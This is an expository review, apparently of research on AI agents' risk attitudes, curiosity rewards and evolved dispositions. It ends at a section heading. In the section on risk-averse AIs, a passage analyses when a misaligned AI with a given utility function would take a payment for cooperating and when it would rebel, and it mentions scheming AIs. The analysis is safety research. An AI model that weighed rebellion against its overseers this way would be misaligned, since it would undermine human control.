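If rational people can have different attitudes to risk, someone has to decide which attitude an agent acting for them should have. Thoma's example is an automated rescue centre that can attend only one of two accidents. It would certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A centre that maximises the expected number of lives saved always goes to the second. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would go to the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

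She then supposes that a designer has to settle 100 such cases at once. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, with about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. For the designer, insisting on the safe option seems unreasonable. An agent that stands in for an individual user or coordinator may therefore need to be risk-averse, while one that stands in for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral. Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² favors the first accident in a single case but the second in the series, because it values one trip to the second accident at 0.75 lives and 100 trips at about 140. Two people with the same risk attitude could therefore disagree about how the agent should act if one considers a single rescue and the other considers a hundred.

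The argument for risk neutrality is weaker when the risky option is only slightly better on average. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 lives on average, compared with one for the safe option. Over 100 cases, always taking that chance would save fewer people than the safe option about 46% of the time. The risky policy would need roughly 14,000 cases to have a 95% chance of saving more people.

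The argument also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when copies of the same program make all the decisions. Suppose the 50% estimate at the second accident is right on average, but a flaw in the program's model means the true chance is either 30% in every case or 70% in every case. The chance of saving fewer than 100 people then rises from 0.04% to about 39%.

Thoma doesn't choose between the individual's perspective and the designer's. She argues that people reasonably disagree about risk and that users may feel responsible for what their agents do, which both favour the individual's perspective. She suggests letting users adjust an agent's risk attitude, as some authors have proposed for its ethics. She also points out that designers settle many cases at once and that ignoring this could lead to more deaths, which favours the designer's perspective. But adopting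 that perspective would give companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make for themselves.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an agent. A "proxy agent" represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" is meant to get good results, so its developers can choose its attitude or offer a few versions. The choice depends partly on why people care about risk. If they value caution only as a way of getting what they want, a tool that gets it in another way has served them well. But if they also object to having risks taken on their behalf, a gamble wrongs them even when it succeeds.

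Agents that copied their users' risk attitudes would often be cautious. In lottery experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. But individual attitudes are hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that what people say about their general attitude to risk is more reliable than their choices among lotteries, and that matching users to a few preset classes may work better than training an agent on each person's choices. They compare these classes to the conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios that investment firms offer.

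When the user's attitude is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Thoma calls a similar principle attractive. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's recommendation considers losses but not missed gains. A client whose financial adviser is too cautious may retire with much less money, and has reason to complain. Giving more weight to avoiding losses already assumes a risk-averse view.

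It also matters who bears the results. The rescue centre's good and bad outcomes can be added together if the aim is to save as many people as possible. But if an agent manages 100 people's retirement savings separately, one client's gain doesn't compensate another for being ruined. Even if risk-neutral investing makes the clients richer on average, each client could reasonably refuse it.

More recent work treats risk aversion as a safety measure. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. If such a system turned out to have harmful goals, it might prefer a fairly safe payment for cooperating to a small chance of a successful rebellion. A reply in Forethought's newsletter points out that this is consistent with expected utility theory,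 because the caution comes from the curvature of the utility function.

How much protection risk aversion gives depends on the shape of the utility function. Suppose an AI can take a sure payment of 1 or rebel with a 10% chance of success, and gets nothing if it fails. With square-root utility, it takes the payment if success would bring 50 but rebels if success would bring 200. With the exponential utility −exp(−x), which levels off, no prize is large enough to make it rebel unless its chance of success is above about 63%. In an online discussion, *Risk Averse AIs*, one commenter doubted that trained risk aversion would carry over to situations very different from training if the system was badly misaligned. Another concern raised there was that a scheming AI might become too cautious to accept any deal.

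Developers could also let someone else choose the agent's risk attitude. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a character that is risk-neutral by default but adopts an exponential utility function when its developer or operator specifies the coefficient. By default, it would choose a coin toss for $100 or nothing over a sure $40. With a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, it would value the toss at only about $38 and take the $40.

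Language models may be cautious even when no one has asked them to be. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, choices among options with the same expected value, such as a sure gain of 0.5, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 2. Both models took the sure gain every time. The paper interprets this as an aversion to variance, but because the expected values were equal, the result may only show how the models break ties. Lowering the sure gain to 0.45 would test whether they would accept a lower expected reward to avoid risk.

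## What have experiments with curiosity and personality traits in artificial agents found?

Researchers can vary one disposition, hold the rest of the agent fixed and compare its scores in several environments. The theory covered so far implies that the best setting should change with the environment. Experiments can show how much it changes, at least in the environments studied.

### Searching for the best reward

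Singh et al. treat the choice of a disposition as a search. The designer fixes a learning agent, a score, a collection of environments and a probability P(μ) for each environment. The agent learns from an internal reward r, which need not equal the score. The designer looks for the r that maximises

Σ P(μ) × (expected score in μ of the agent that learns from r).

This applies the best-on-average criterion from the first section to rewards. The search includes rewards that simply restate the score, so the best reward can't do worse on average than those. Singh et al. wanted to know when the best reward does better, and what it then rewards the agent for.

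In Singh et al.'s first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with a box in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout a life but could be in different corners in another life. A closed box always contained food. After opening a box, the agent had one step in which to eat before the food escaped, and the open box then closed with probability 0.1 on each step. The score was the number of times the agent ate. Singh et al. tried 54,000 rewards that depended on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open. They gave each reward the learning rate and epsilon that suited it best.

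The best reward function rewarded the agent for eating and also gave a higher reward for the moment when a box opened than for other moments when the agent was hungry. The agent learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. With the best reward function based on eating alone, the agent mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running was better because a box stayed open for 10 steps on average, which was longer than the average walk between boxes. Singh et al. chose the closing probability with this in mind. If boxes had closed after two steps on average, waiting would have been better.

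They also tested agents that lived twice as long but found food only in the second half of their lives. Nothing these agents did in the first half could raise their score at the time, but the best reward still made them spend it opening boxes, so they knew where to go when the food appeared. This reward was 0.04 higher for opening a box than for other moments when the agent was hungry, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 higher when food was available throughout. The search was too coarse for the exact figures to mean much. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the best one, and those agents spent too little time eating, so more interest in boxes wasn't always better.

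Two reward functions can express the same goal but produce different amounts of exploration. An agent that gets 0.7 for eating and 0 otherwise has the same goal as one that gets 0.7 for eating and −0.005 otherwise. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the second agent's value estimates for actions that don't lead to food drift down towards −0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = −0.5. Estimates for untried actions start near zero, which is higher, so the agent tries those actions. In the experiment, the best reward function performed much better than the best one that gave exactly 0 for hunger.

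The second experiment found a larger effect. A simulated bird searched for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors, and could see the worm only when it reached the right end. Each time the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird's reward combined eating with novelty. An action that the bird had last taken in the same place n steps ago had a novelty of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for 2 steps and 0.99 for 100. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, over 200 runs.

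| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent whose only goal was to eat did far worse than one that moved at random. It learned by counting what had followed each action, and it assumed that only what it could currently see mattered. It ate its first worm at the end of a corridor and had no record of worms anywhere else, so it kept returning there, although no worm could appear in that corridor again until it had eaten one in another.

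### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

Singh et al. point out that a reward equal to the agent's score would be enough if the agent had unlimited time and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. The agents in the first experiment had too little time, and the bird had a false model of its environment. Singh et al. argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for such limitations.

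Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead and food is five steps away. The food is too far away to affect which direction the agent chooses, so a small reward for entering new places can help it get close enough to plan a path to the food. An agent that plans five steps ahead would go straight to the food, and the same reward could only distract it.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued similarly about people that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about their number of descendants, but that without that understanding, it helps to value things like food and sex in themselves.

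The best level of curiosity therefore depends on the agent as well as the environment. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could eat about 1,150 worms in 10,000 steps with no reward for novelty. The high weight on novelty in the table partly makes up for the lack of this memory, so it does not show that foraging in corridors calls for a very curious agent.

### Curiosity on its own

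A more common form of curiosity rewards an agent for being surprised. The agent trains a model to predict what will follow each of its actions, and its reward is the size of the model's error. The reward therefore shrinks as places become familiar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. The agents never saw the game's score. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can do well in some games just by trying to stay alive.

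In about 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the model represented the screen, the curious agent scored higher than one that acted at random. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball into a wall of bricks, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as the player breaks more of them. Losing brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. So an agent rewarded only for surprises learned to keep the ball in play. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

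Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in these games because designers guide players by giving them new things to see. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than a random player, and even beating a random player takes little skill. When both players in a game of Pong were curious, neither had a reason to win, and their rallies grew so long that the game software stopped working properly. The study shows that curiosity often leads to higher scores in games made for people, but it didn't vary the amount of curiosity, so it can't show which amount is best.

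Burda and colleagues compared agents with and without curiosity in a maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was at the far end. The agent without curiosity never found the reward, while the curious agent usually learned to reach it every time.

Then they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The next channel is unpredictable, so the model keeps making errors and the agent keeps collecting its curiosity reward. The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently when trained for long enough.

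A simple calculation shows how such a distraction limits the useful amount of curiosity. Suppose the television shows one of two pictures, coded as 0 and 1, with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. If the curiosity reward is this error multiplied by a weight c, watching gives a reward of 0.25c per step forever. Suppose the agent already knows the rest of the maze, and a trip to the goal takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 1, or 0.05 per step. The agent should prefer the television if c is above 0.2. In the same maze without a television, a c of 0.3 would do no harm once the maze was familiar.

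The kind of curiosity matters as well as the amount. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe an early proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward an agent for improving its predictions. Such an agent should lose interest in the television, because its predictions there can't improve.

### Bonuses tuned on one game

Early results for agents that learned from a game's score plus a curiosity bonus were promising but uneven. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested bonuses on 14 Atari games and found that agents learned significantly faster than with epsilon-greedy exploration. But bonuses lowered the score in Q*bert, because the game changed so dramatically that the prediction model couldn't adapt and gave nearly the same bonus to almost every state.

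*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used a bonus for states the agent had seldom visited. The bonus helped most in Venture and Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross many rooms full of traps. The researchers picked five games because epsilon-greedy agents explored them poorly, so the results are weak evidence about other games.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether such gains carried over to other games. They noted that earlier studies had used different learning algorithms and training lengths, which made it hard to tell how much the bonuses had contributed. They gave every agent the same strong learning algorithm and 200 million frames of play. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then used the same settings in other games.

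On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did poorly, while agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and one reached 5,000. On the other games considered hard to explore, the researchers saw no difference between bonuses and epsilon-greedy, except on Gravitar, where epsilon-greedy did much better. On a set of mostly easy games, the bonus that had reached 5,000 points did worse than epsilon-greedy on every game except Seaquest, and two other bonuses matched epsilon-greedy.

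A curiosity bonus can hurt in an easy game because it continues after the agent has learned all it needs. Suppose a state visited N times gives a bonus of w/√N, where w is a fixed weight, and the agent has already found an action that gives a reward of 1. The agent will prefer an otherwise worthless state until N reaches w², which takes one visit with a weight of 1 and 100 visits with a weight of 10. If there are 1,000 such states, the agent with the higher weight uses about 100,000 steps visiting them. The same persistence could be worthwhile in a game where one of those states led to the only reward.

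Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a single curiosity setting across environments, and a setting that worked well in one game did not work well in general. But it doesn't show that each game has its own best weight, because Taïga and colleagues didn't search for a separate weight in each one. The bonuses may also be of little use outside Montezuma's Revenge at any weight. Epsilon fell to 0.01 within the first million frames, so the epsilon-greedy agents were close to greedy for most of their training. The results on easy games therefore mainly show that very little exploration was enough there.

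The hard games may also have been easier than they seemed. Researchers had classified them as hard because an older learning algorithm did badly on them, and Taïga and colleagues suggest that later progress may have come from a better algorithm rather than better exploration. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), a longer paper from the same group, notes that agents with bonuses had by then passed the human average on games like Montezuma's Revenge. Those scores can't show how much curiosity contributed if the learning algorithm improved at the same time.

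The most consistent method in the 2019 comparison added noise to the agent's neural network and trained the agent only on the game's real score, with no bonus. Agent57 instead chooses among bonuses as it plays, and a later section covers agents of that kind.

### Greedy language models

Language models have dispositions that nobody chose directly. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave bandit problems to three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small Google models that newer ones have since surpassed. In a typical problem, the model read that it was in a room with coloured buttons. It then made 50 presses, seeing the rewards from all its earlier presses before choosing each button.

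With 10 buttons, the two larger models tried 6.5 of them on average and the smallest tried 4. The models did nearly all of this exploration in the first 10 steps, then settled on the best button they had found. When the researchers stopped them from reasoning in text before answering, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

Models can try few buttons for different reasons. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The largest did so only 14% of the time and usually chose the button that had given the best rewards. The smallest model was therefore copying more than it was being greedy. Counting only the buttons each model tried would have made both seem to lack curiosity.

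The largest model also usually failed to act on its own calculations. The researchers asked it to use the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a shrinking bonus to each button's average payoff, much like Lattimore's algorithm for bandits. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only about a fifth of the time, and more than half the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, described in the first section, found a related gap between what agents discover and what they use.

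Schmied and colleagues then used rewards to train the models on their own reasoning and choices. The smallest model explored less at first, but after 30,000 updates the share of buttons it tried had risen by 12 percentage points and its regret had fallen. Adding a bonus of 1 during training each time it tried a new button raised that share from about 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. The simplest change, requiring the agent to try every button once at the start, helped most. With this change and no extra training, the largest model did almost as well as UCB.

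Greed is a weakness in the 10-button problems because 50 presses are enough to try every button several times. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 presses, although the largest tried only 45% of the buttons. UCB had to spend its first 20 presses trying each button once. Schmied and colleagues call this result an artefact of the short run, and UCB would presumably have overtaken the models in a longer one. But the length of the run is part of the environment, and the greedy models did better in this short one.

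The bonus of 1 would fail if there were 100 buttons, 50 presses, and average payoffs that differed by less than 1. An agent maximising payoff plus bonus would press a new button every time and never use what it had learned. The best bonus therefore depends on the number of options, the length of the run and the size of the payoffs. Developers who train models to reason must similarly choose how much risk-seeking to build in, as the simulation by Jiang and colleagues in the first section illustrated.

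### Personality in text adventures

In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of traits using 25 text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open window" and reads what happens. Their agents learned to estimate the value of each possible command, and a separate language model judged whether the command fitted a personality trait. The agent added a fixed amount to its estimate if the command fitted the trait and subtracted the same amount if it fitted the opposite trait. Lim and colleagues built 16 agents, one high and one low in each of eight traits, including openness, which covers curiosity and a taste for new experiences. They compared these with an agent that had no added personality.

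They report results for 15 games, because in the other 10 every agent failed to score in over 90% of attempts. High openness had the highest average score. These are the averages and five of the individual games:

| Game | No added trait | Low openness | High openness | Highest score of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 4.0 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 (high openness) |
| Seastalker | 5.1 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 (high openness) |
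| Zork 1 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 (low extraversion, low neuroticism) |
| Moonmist | 6.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 8.2 (high psychopathy) |
| Wishbringer | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 (high neuroticism) |
| Average of 15 games | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 (high openness) |

The agent with high openness was best or tied for best in 11 of the 15 games. In the other four, the best agent beat it by at most 0.6. Every other agent fell at least 1.2 short of the best in at least one game, so high openness also had the smallest worst-case regret across these games. The difference between high openness and no added trait was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), even given that the researchers tested eight traits.

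The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In Zork 1, those with high openness reached an average of 1.2 places far from the start per game, compared with 0.3 for those with low openness, and took twice as many actions that earned points.

This is good evidence that one setting can do well across similar environments, but much weaker evidence that a setting can be good in general, because text adventures reward players for going to new places and trying things. When Lim and colleagues had GPT-4 label the steps in the games' official solutions, 18.6% fitted high openness best and 2.1% fitted low openness best. None of the games tests whether openness would help an agent that sorts parcels or manages a budget.

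Some of the gain may also be unrelated to openness. Over half of the gain comes from Trinity, Seastalker and Zork 1. In Zork 1, all 16 agents with an added trait beat the one without, including the agent with low openness. In Trinity 15 of them did, and in Seastalker 14. Perhaps almost any change to the learner's own estimates helped in these games, or perhaps the agent without a trait scored low by chance, since each score comes from only three training runs. A fairer baseline would add and subtract the same amounts at random.

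The traits also may not be what their names suggest. The model that rated the commands was trained on 120,000 examples written by GPT-4. Its accuracy was 83% on a personality questionnaire that it hadn't been trained on, but only 51% on essays by real people, where guessing would give 33%. It may also rate "open window" as open-minded when the command is just the way to get into the house. The agent meant to be high in psychopathy chose more commands that the model rated low in psychopathy than the agent without a trait did. Its average score was still among the highest, behind that of the agent with high openness.

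The study compares only high openness, low openness and no added trait, so it can't show whether a stronger or weaker push towards openness would be better. It also used only one kind of learner, and a more capable agent might gain much less from the same push or need a different one.

### Cautious and curious robots

In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a robot dog five personalities: lazy, playful, cautious, working and curious. A large language model turned a three-sentence description of each personality into goals and rewards, then revised them every night based on the day's events. The researchers ran the robot in a real office building but compared the personalities in a simulator, where an empty battery ended the run.

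On the first day, all five robots ran out of power. The cautious robot never explored but still failed, so a description that mentions avoiding risk didn't protect it from its main risk, running out of power. By the third day, after two revisions, all five lasted 24 hours and had at least 72% of their battery left. The playful robot had raised its minimum battery level for exploring from 35% to 40%, and exploration had fallen from 29% to 17% of its actions.

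The personalities didn't always predict what the robot would do. When told to explore with a low battery, the lazy robot never rested in ten trials, while the cautious one rested in two and returned home or showed affection in two others. A designer who wanted a robot that conserves power would have learned more from these trials than from the personality descriptions.

Liu and colleagues tested all five personalities in only one simulated building, and by the third day the robots no longer differed in survival. A building with fewer chargers might have favoured the lazy robot, and one where the chargers moved each day might have favoured the curious one.

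## Which dispositions does selection favour in different environments?

A researcher can use selection to search for good settings, much as Singh et al. searched for good rewards. Each member of a population has its own settings. Members that score well in their environment leave more copies, and some copies differ slightly from their parents. After many generations, most surviving settings are ones that did well in that environment. The researcher can then change the environment and see whether different settings survive.

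### Risk aversion from fast learning

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved simulated bumblebees that looked for nectar among blue and yellow flowers. Each bee made 100 flights, and its 28 genes controlled how it chose flowers and how it learned. Flowers of one colour always held 0.7 microlitres of nectar. A fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre, and the rest were empty. The colours swapped contents at an unpredictable point in the middle of each bee's life, so a bee couldn't inherit the right preference and had to learn it. Bees that gathered more nectar were more likely to become parents. Five of the ten runs, each lasting 500 generations, produced bees that learned.

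The researchers then moved 200 of these bees to a field where one colour always held 0.5 microlitres and the other held 1 microlitre half the time. Both colours gave the same average, but the bees clearly preferred the steady one. The steady flowers had also been the better ones while the bees evolved, which might have explained the preference. So Niv and colleagues evolved new populations in a field where both colours were steady, at 0.8 and 0.3 microlitres. These bees also avoided variable flowers, although they had never met one while evolving.

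The bees' utility was linear in nectar, so the curvature of a utility function can't explain their caution. The explanation is the speed at which they learned. In simplified form, a bee updates its estimate for a colour after each visit as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (nectar found − old estimate).

The learning rate η evolved to about 0.8, so a single empty flower lowers an estimate of 0.5 to 0.1. The bee then prefers the steady colour and rarely goes back to the variable one, so the low estimate remains. A full flower raises the estimate to 0.9, but the bee then returns and soon finds an empty one. Bad impressions therefore last longer than good ones. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, call this the "hot stove effect", since someone burned by one stove may never find out that most stoves are cold.

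For example, suppose a bee remembers only its latest visit to the variable colour, and chooses the colour with the higher estimate 90% of the time. Its estimate for the variable colour is 0 about 90% of the time and 1 otherwise, so it makes only 18% of its visits to variable flowers. Niv and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions about how bees choose, that this share is below half at any learning rate above zero and falls as the learning rate rises.

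This caution doesn't reduce the bee's intake when the two kinds of flower have equal averages, but it can when the variable flowers average more. If the full variable flowers held 1.2 microlitres, the bee in the example would still make only 18% of its visits to variable flowers and would average 0.518 microlitres, although it could average 0.6 by visiting only those. Arbilly, Motro and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of social learning when high expected payoffs are associated with high risk of failure*, make the same point about foragers that learn to avoid the best patches. The bees evolved to learn quickly because their flowers swapped contents, and risk aversion was a side effect.

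Selection may favour slower learning and less caution where payoffs never change, but the evidence is mixed. In *On Reinforcement Learning, Nurturing, and the Evolution of Risk Neutrality*, Robb and Hougen let only the learning rate evolve, in agents that chose 500 times between a sure 100 and a 50% chance of 220. In most runs the learning rate fell to about 0.2, as expected. When the first 150 choices didn't count towards an agent's score, it rose to about 0.8, although they had predicted that this free practice would make agents less cautious. They got roughly the results they had predicted only after adding a third option, a gamble that was worse on average than the sure 100. This is weak support for their hypotheses, because they looked for conditions that would fit them, but it does show that a small change in the options can reverse what evolves.

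### Learning more from good news or from bad

*Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) studies two dispositions. An agent with a **positivity bias** changes its estimate more when an outcome is better than expected than when it is worse. An agent with **perseveration** tends to repeat its past choices whatever their results, while one with the opposite disposition tends to switch between options.

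Each simulated population had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 160 choices between pairs of options. An agent's score was how often it chose the better option. In each generation, the worst 5% left no copies and the best 5% left two each. Each environment had 100 runs of 200 generations. In the environments in the last three rows of the table, the better option became the worse one at fixed intervals.

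| Environment | Runs that evolved a positivity bias | Runs that evolved perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (options pay 5% and 55% of the time) | 100% | 52% |
| Medium (25% and 75%) | 100% | 52% |
| Rich (45% and 95%) | 36% | 80% |
| Easy (5% and 95%) | 100% | 84% |
| Difficult (45% and 55%) | 100% | 0% |
| One reversal | 100% | 0% |
| Seven reversals | 96% | 0% |
| 31 reversals | 0% | 0% |

The difference between poor and rich environments arises because it helps to learn more from whichever outcome is rarer. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the agent's learning rates are α₊ after a reward and α₋ after a failure. Its estimate Q settles around the point where upward and downward changes balance:

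pα₊(1 − Q) = (1 − p)α₋Q, which gives Q = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋).

With equal learning rates, the estimates match the true probabilities. In the poor environment these are 0.05 and 0.55, a gap of 0.50. If the agent learns four times as fast from rewards as from failures, the estimates rise to 0.17 and 0.83, and the gap widens to 0.66. Both estimates are now too high, but a run of bad luck is less likely to make the better option look worse. In the rich environment, the same bias gives estimates of 0.77 and 0.99, a gap of only 0.22. There the agent should learn four times as fast from failures as from rewards, which also gives a gap of 0.66.

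This can't be the whole explanation, because a positivity bias evolved every time in the medium environment, even though equal learning rates give the widest gap there. An agent with the bias probably also benefits from not abandoning a good option after one failure. Hoxha and colleagues describe the bias as a way of cancelling noise.

A failure is more informative when the options swap often. Suppose the better option pays 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, and the agent has been choosing the better one. If the options swap on a fifth of steps, the chance that they have just swapped is 43% after a failure. If they swap once in 160 steps, the chance is under 2%. The agent should take failures seriously in the first environment and mostly ignore them in the second.

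Hoxha and colleagues also evolved agents across all nine of their changeable environments together. A positivity bias won overall, although it lost in the three environments with 31 reversals. Those three had less influence on the outcome because they were in the minority and because agents chose less accurately in them, whatever their settings. As with any average over environments, the result depends on which ones the researcher includes.

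Perseveration is harder to interpret because, in the medium environment, whether it evolved depended on the starting settings. Populations that began with every setting at zero always evolved it, while those that began with a positivity bias never did. With random starting settings, it evolved in 52% of runs in one set and 36% in another. Selection can therefore stop at a setting that is good enough but not the best, and its results are weaker evidence about the best setting when they depend on the starting point.

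### Rare gambles in small populations

In the examples so far, caution was a by-product of learning. Selection can also favour caution directly, even when every gamble has the same average payoff. Suppose each agent inherits a number p and gambles once in its life, receiving 1/p with probability p and otherwise nothing. An agent with p = 1 always gets 1, while an agent with p = 0.01 has a 1% chance of getting 100. Agents then leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

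If selection favoured neither risk nor safety, p would drift and average about 0.5. In simulations with 100 agents, where 1% of offspring received a new random p, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, which indicates a preference for safety. With 5,000 or 10,000 agents, there was little or no such preference.

Population size matters because an agent's success depends on its share of the total payoff. If one agent with p = 0.01 among 99 safe agents wins, it gets 100 out of a total of 199, so its offspring make up about half of the next generation. Since it wins only one time in a hundred, its expected share is about 0.5%, half its present share of 1%. In a population of 10,000 with 100 such gamblers, their expected share falls only from 1% to 0.99%, because one or two of them usually win in each generation. The geneticist John Gillespie worked out in the 1970s that the disadvantage is roughly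 the variance in payoff divided by population size.

Whether caution evolves depends on the number of competitors rather than the size of the whole population. Simulated populations of over 16,000 agents also evolved caution when they lived in groups of 128 and competed only within their group, even if half the agents moved to another group in each generation.

The gamble also has to be rare and important for selection to favour safety. If each agent receives a guaranteed 9 on top of the gamble, the gamble provides only a tenth of the agent's average payoff, and the variance relative to the square of that average falls by a factor of 100. Repeating a gamble ten times and averaging the results reduces the variance by a factor of ten. In the simulations, both changes weakened the preference for safety, although populations of 50 still evolved it with as many as ten gambles per life. Fan, Tao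 and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, propose a similar pattern for people, with extreme risk aversion for crucial decisions and near risk neutrality for trivial ones. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* adds that the outcome depends on how and when organisms reproduce.

The effect was modest even in small populations. Individual values of p stayed widely spread, and a few very bold agents were usually present.

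### Independent luck and shared luck

*The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) shows that, in a large population, selection favours risk neutrality when individuals' luck is independent and risk aversion when they are all lucky or unlucky at the same time. It builds on the model in *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011), in which offspring inherit their parent's way of choosing between two actions.

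Suppose cautious animals always leave 2 offspring, while bold ones leave 4 or 0.5 on average, with equal probability. The bold animals' average is 2.25. Starting from one animal of each type and ignoring chance extinction, these are typical numbers of descendants after 20 generations:

| Type | Descendants after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| Cautious | About 1 million |
| Bold, each animal's luck independent | About 11 million |
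| Bold, all animals share good and bad years | About 1,000 |

With independent luck, half the bold animals do well in every generation, so their numbers grow by a factor of 2.25 each time. With shared luck, they all do well in a good year and badly in a bad one. One good year and one bad year together multiply their numbers by 4 × 0.5 = 2, while the cautious animals' numbers grow by a factor of 4 over the same two years. Growth compounds as wealth does in Kelly betting, so the type with the higher average growth can still almost certainly end up outnumbered.

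When luck is shared, a lineage grows fastest if a few of its members take the risk. If a sixth of them are bold, the lineage grows by a factor of 2.33 in good years and 1.75 in bad ones. Over one good year and one bad one, it grows by a factor of 4.08, slightly more than the 4 of an entirely cautious lineage. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find more generally that, under shared risk, a population grows fastest if its members differ in how risk-averse they are. So a particular mixture of dispositions may be best even when no single disposition is best for every member.

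### Matching how often each action pays

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply this model to copies of an AI agent. Each copy can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In each generation, people reward one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the others produce none.

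Suppose people reward the task 80% of the time, and a share f of the copies takes the task action. The number of copies is multiplied by mf when people reward the task and by m(1 − f) when they reward conduct. The long-run growth rate is therefore

ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f).

Its slope is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.8. The lineage grows fastest when its copies choose each action as often as people reward it, which is called probability matching. If every copy always chose the task, the lineage would die out the first time people rewarded conduct, which would take five generations on average.

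A copy that follows this mixture is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while one that always chooses the task is right 80% of the time. If each copy's reward were independent of the others', the lineage would do best if every copy always chose the task. If the rewarded action is the same for all copies in half of the generations and independent across copies in the rest, the lineage does best when the share of task choices is about 0.88.

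Exact matching also depends on the assumption that copies taking the wrong action leave no offspring. In the earlier example, bold animals leave some offspring even in bad years. Half the years are good, so matching would make half the animals bold, but the best share is a sixth. Diversifying can therefore help a lineage whose members share the same luck, but the best mix depends on how many offspring are lost when an action is wrong.

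Probability matching can arise in other ways. Niv and colleagues' bees evolved without competitors or shared luck, yet they roughly matched when all full flowers held the same amount but one colour was full more often. The matching came from their fast learning. Niv and colleagues also describe a 1999 experiment in which Anil Seth evolved battery-powered agents that could recharge at two places. Agents that evolved alone always chose the more reliable place, while those that evolved with competitors matched. Matching makes sense for each individual when there is competition. If two places supply 80 and 20 units of food and 100 animals split 80 to 20 between them, each gets one unit, and none can gain by moving.

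People sometimes match probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it succeeds, when they would do better to always choose the one most likely to succeed. *To maximize or randomize?* suggests that they may be applying habits that evolved under shared risk to choices where the risks are independent. This is plausible, but matching could have other causes, so observing it doesn't confirm this explanation.

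### Great tits

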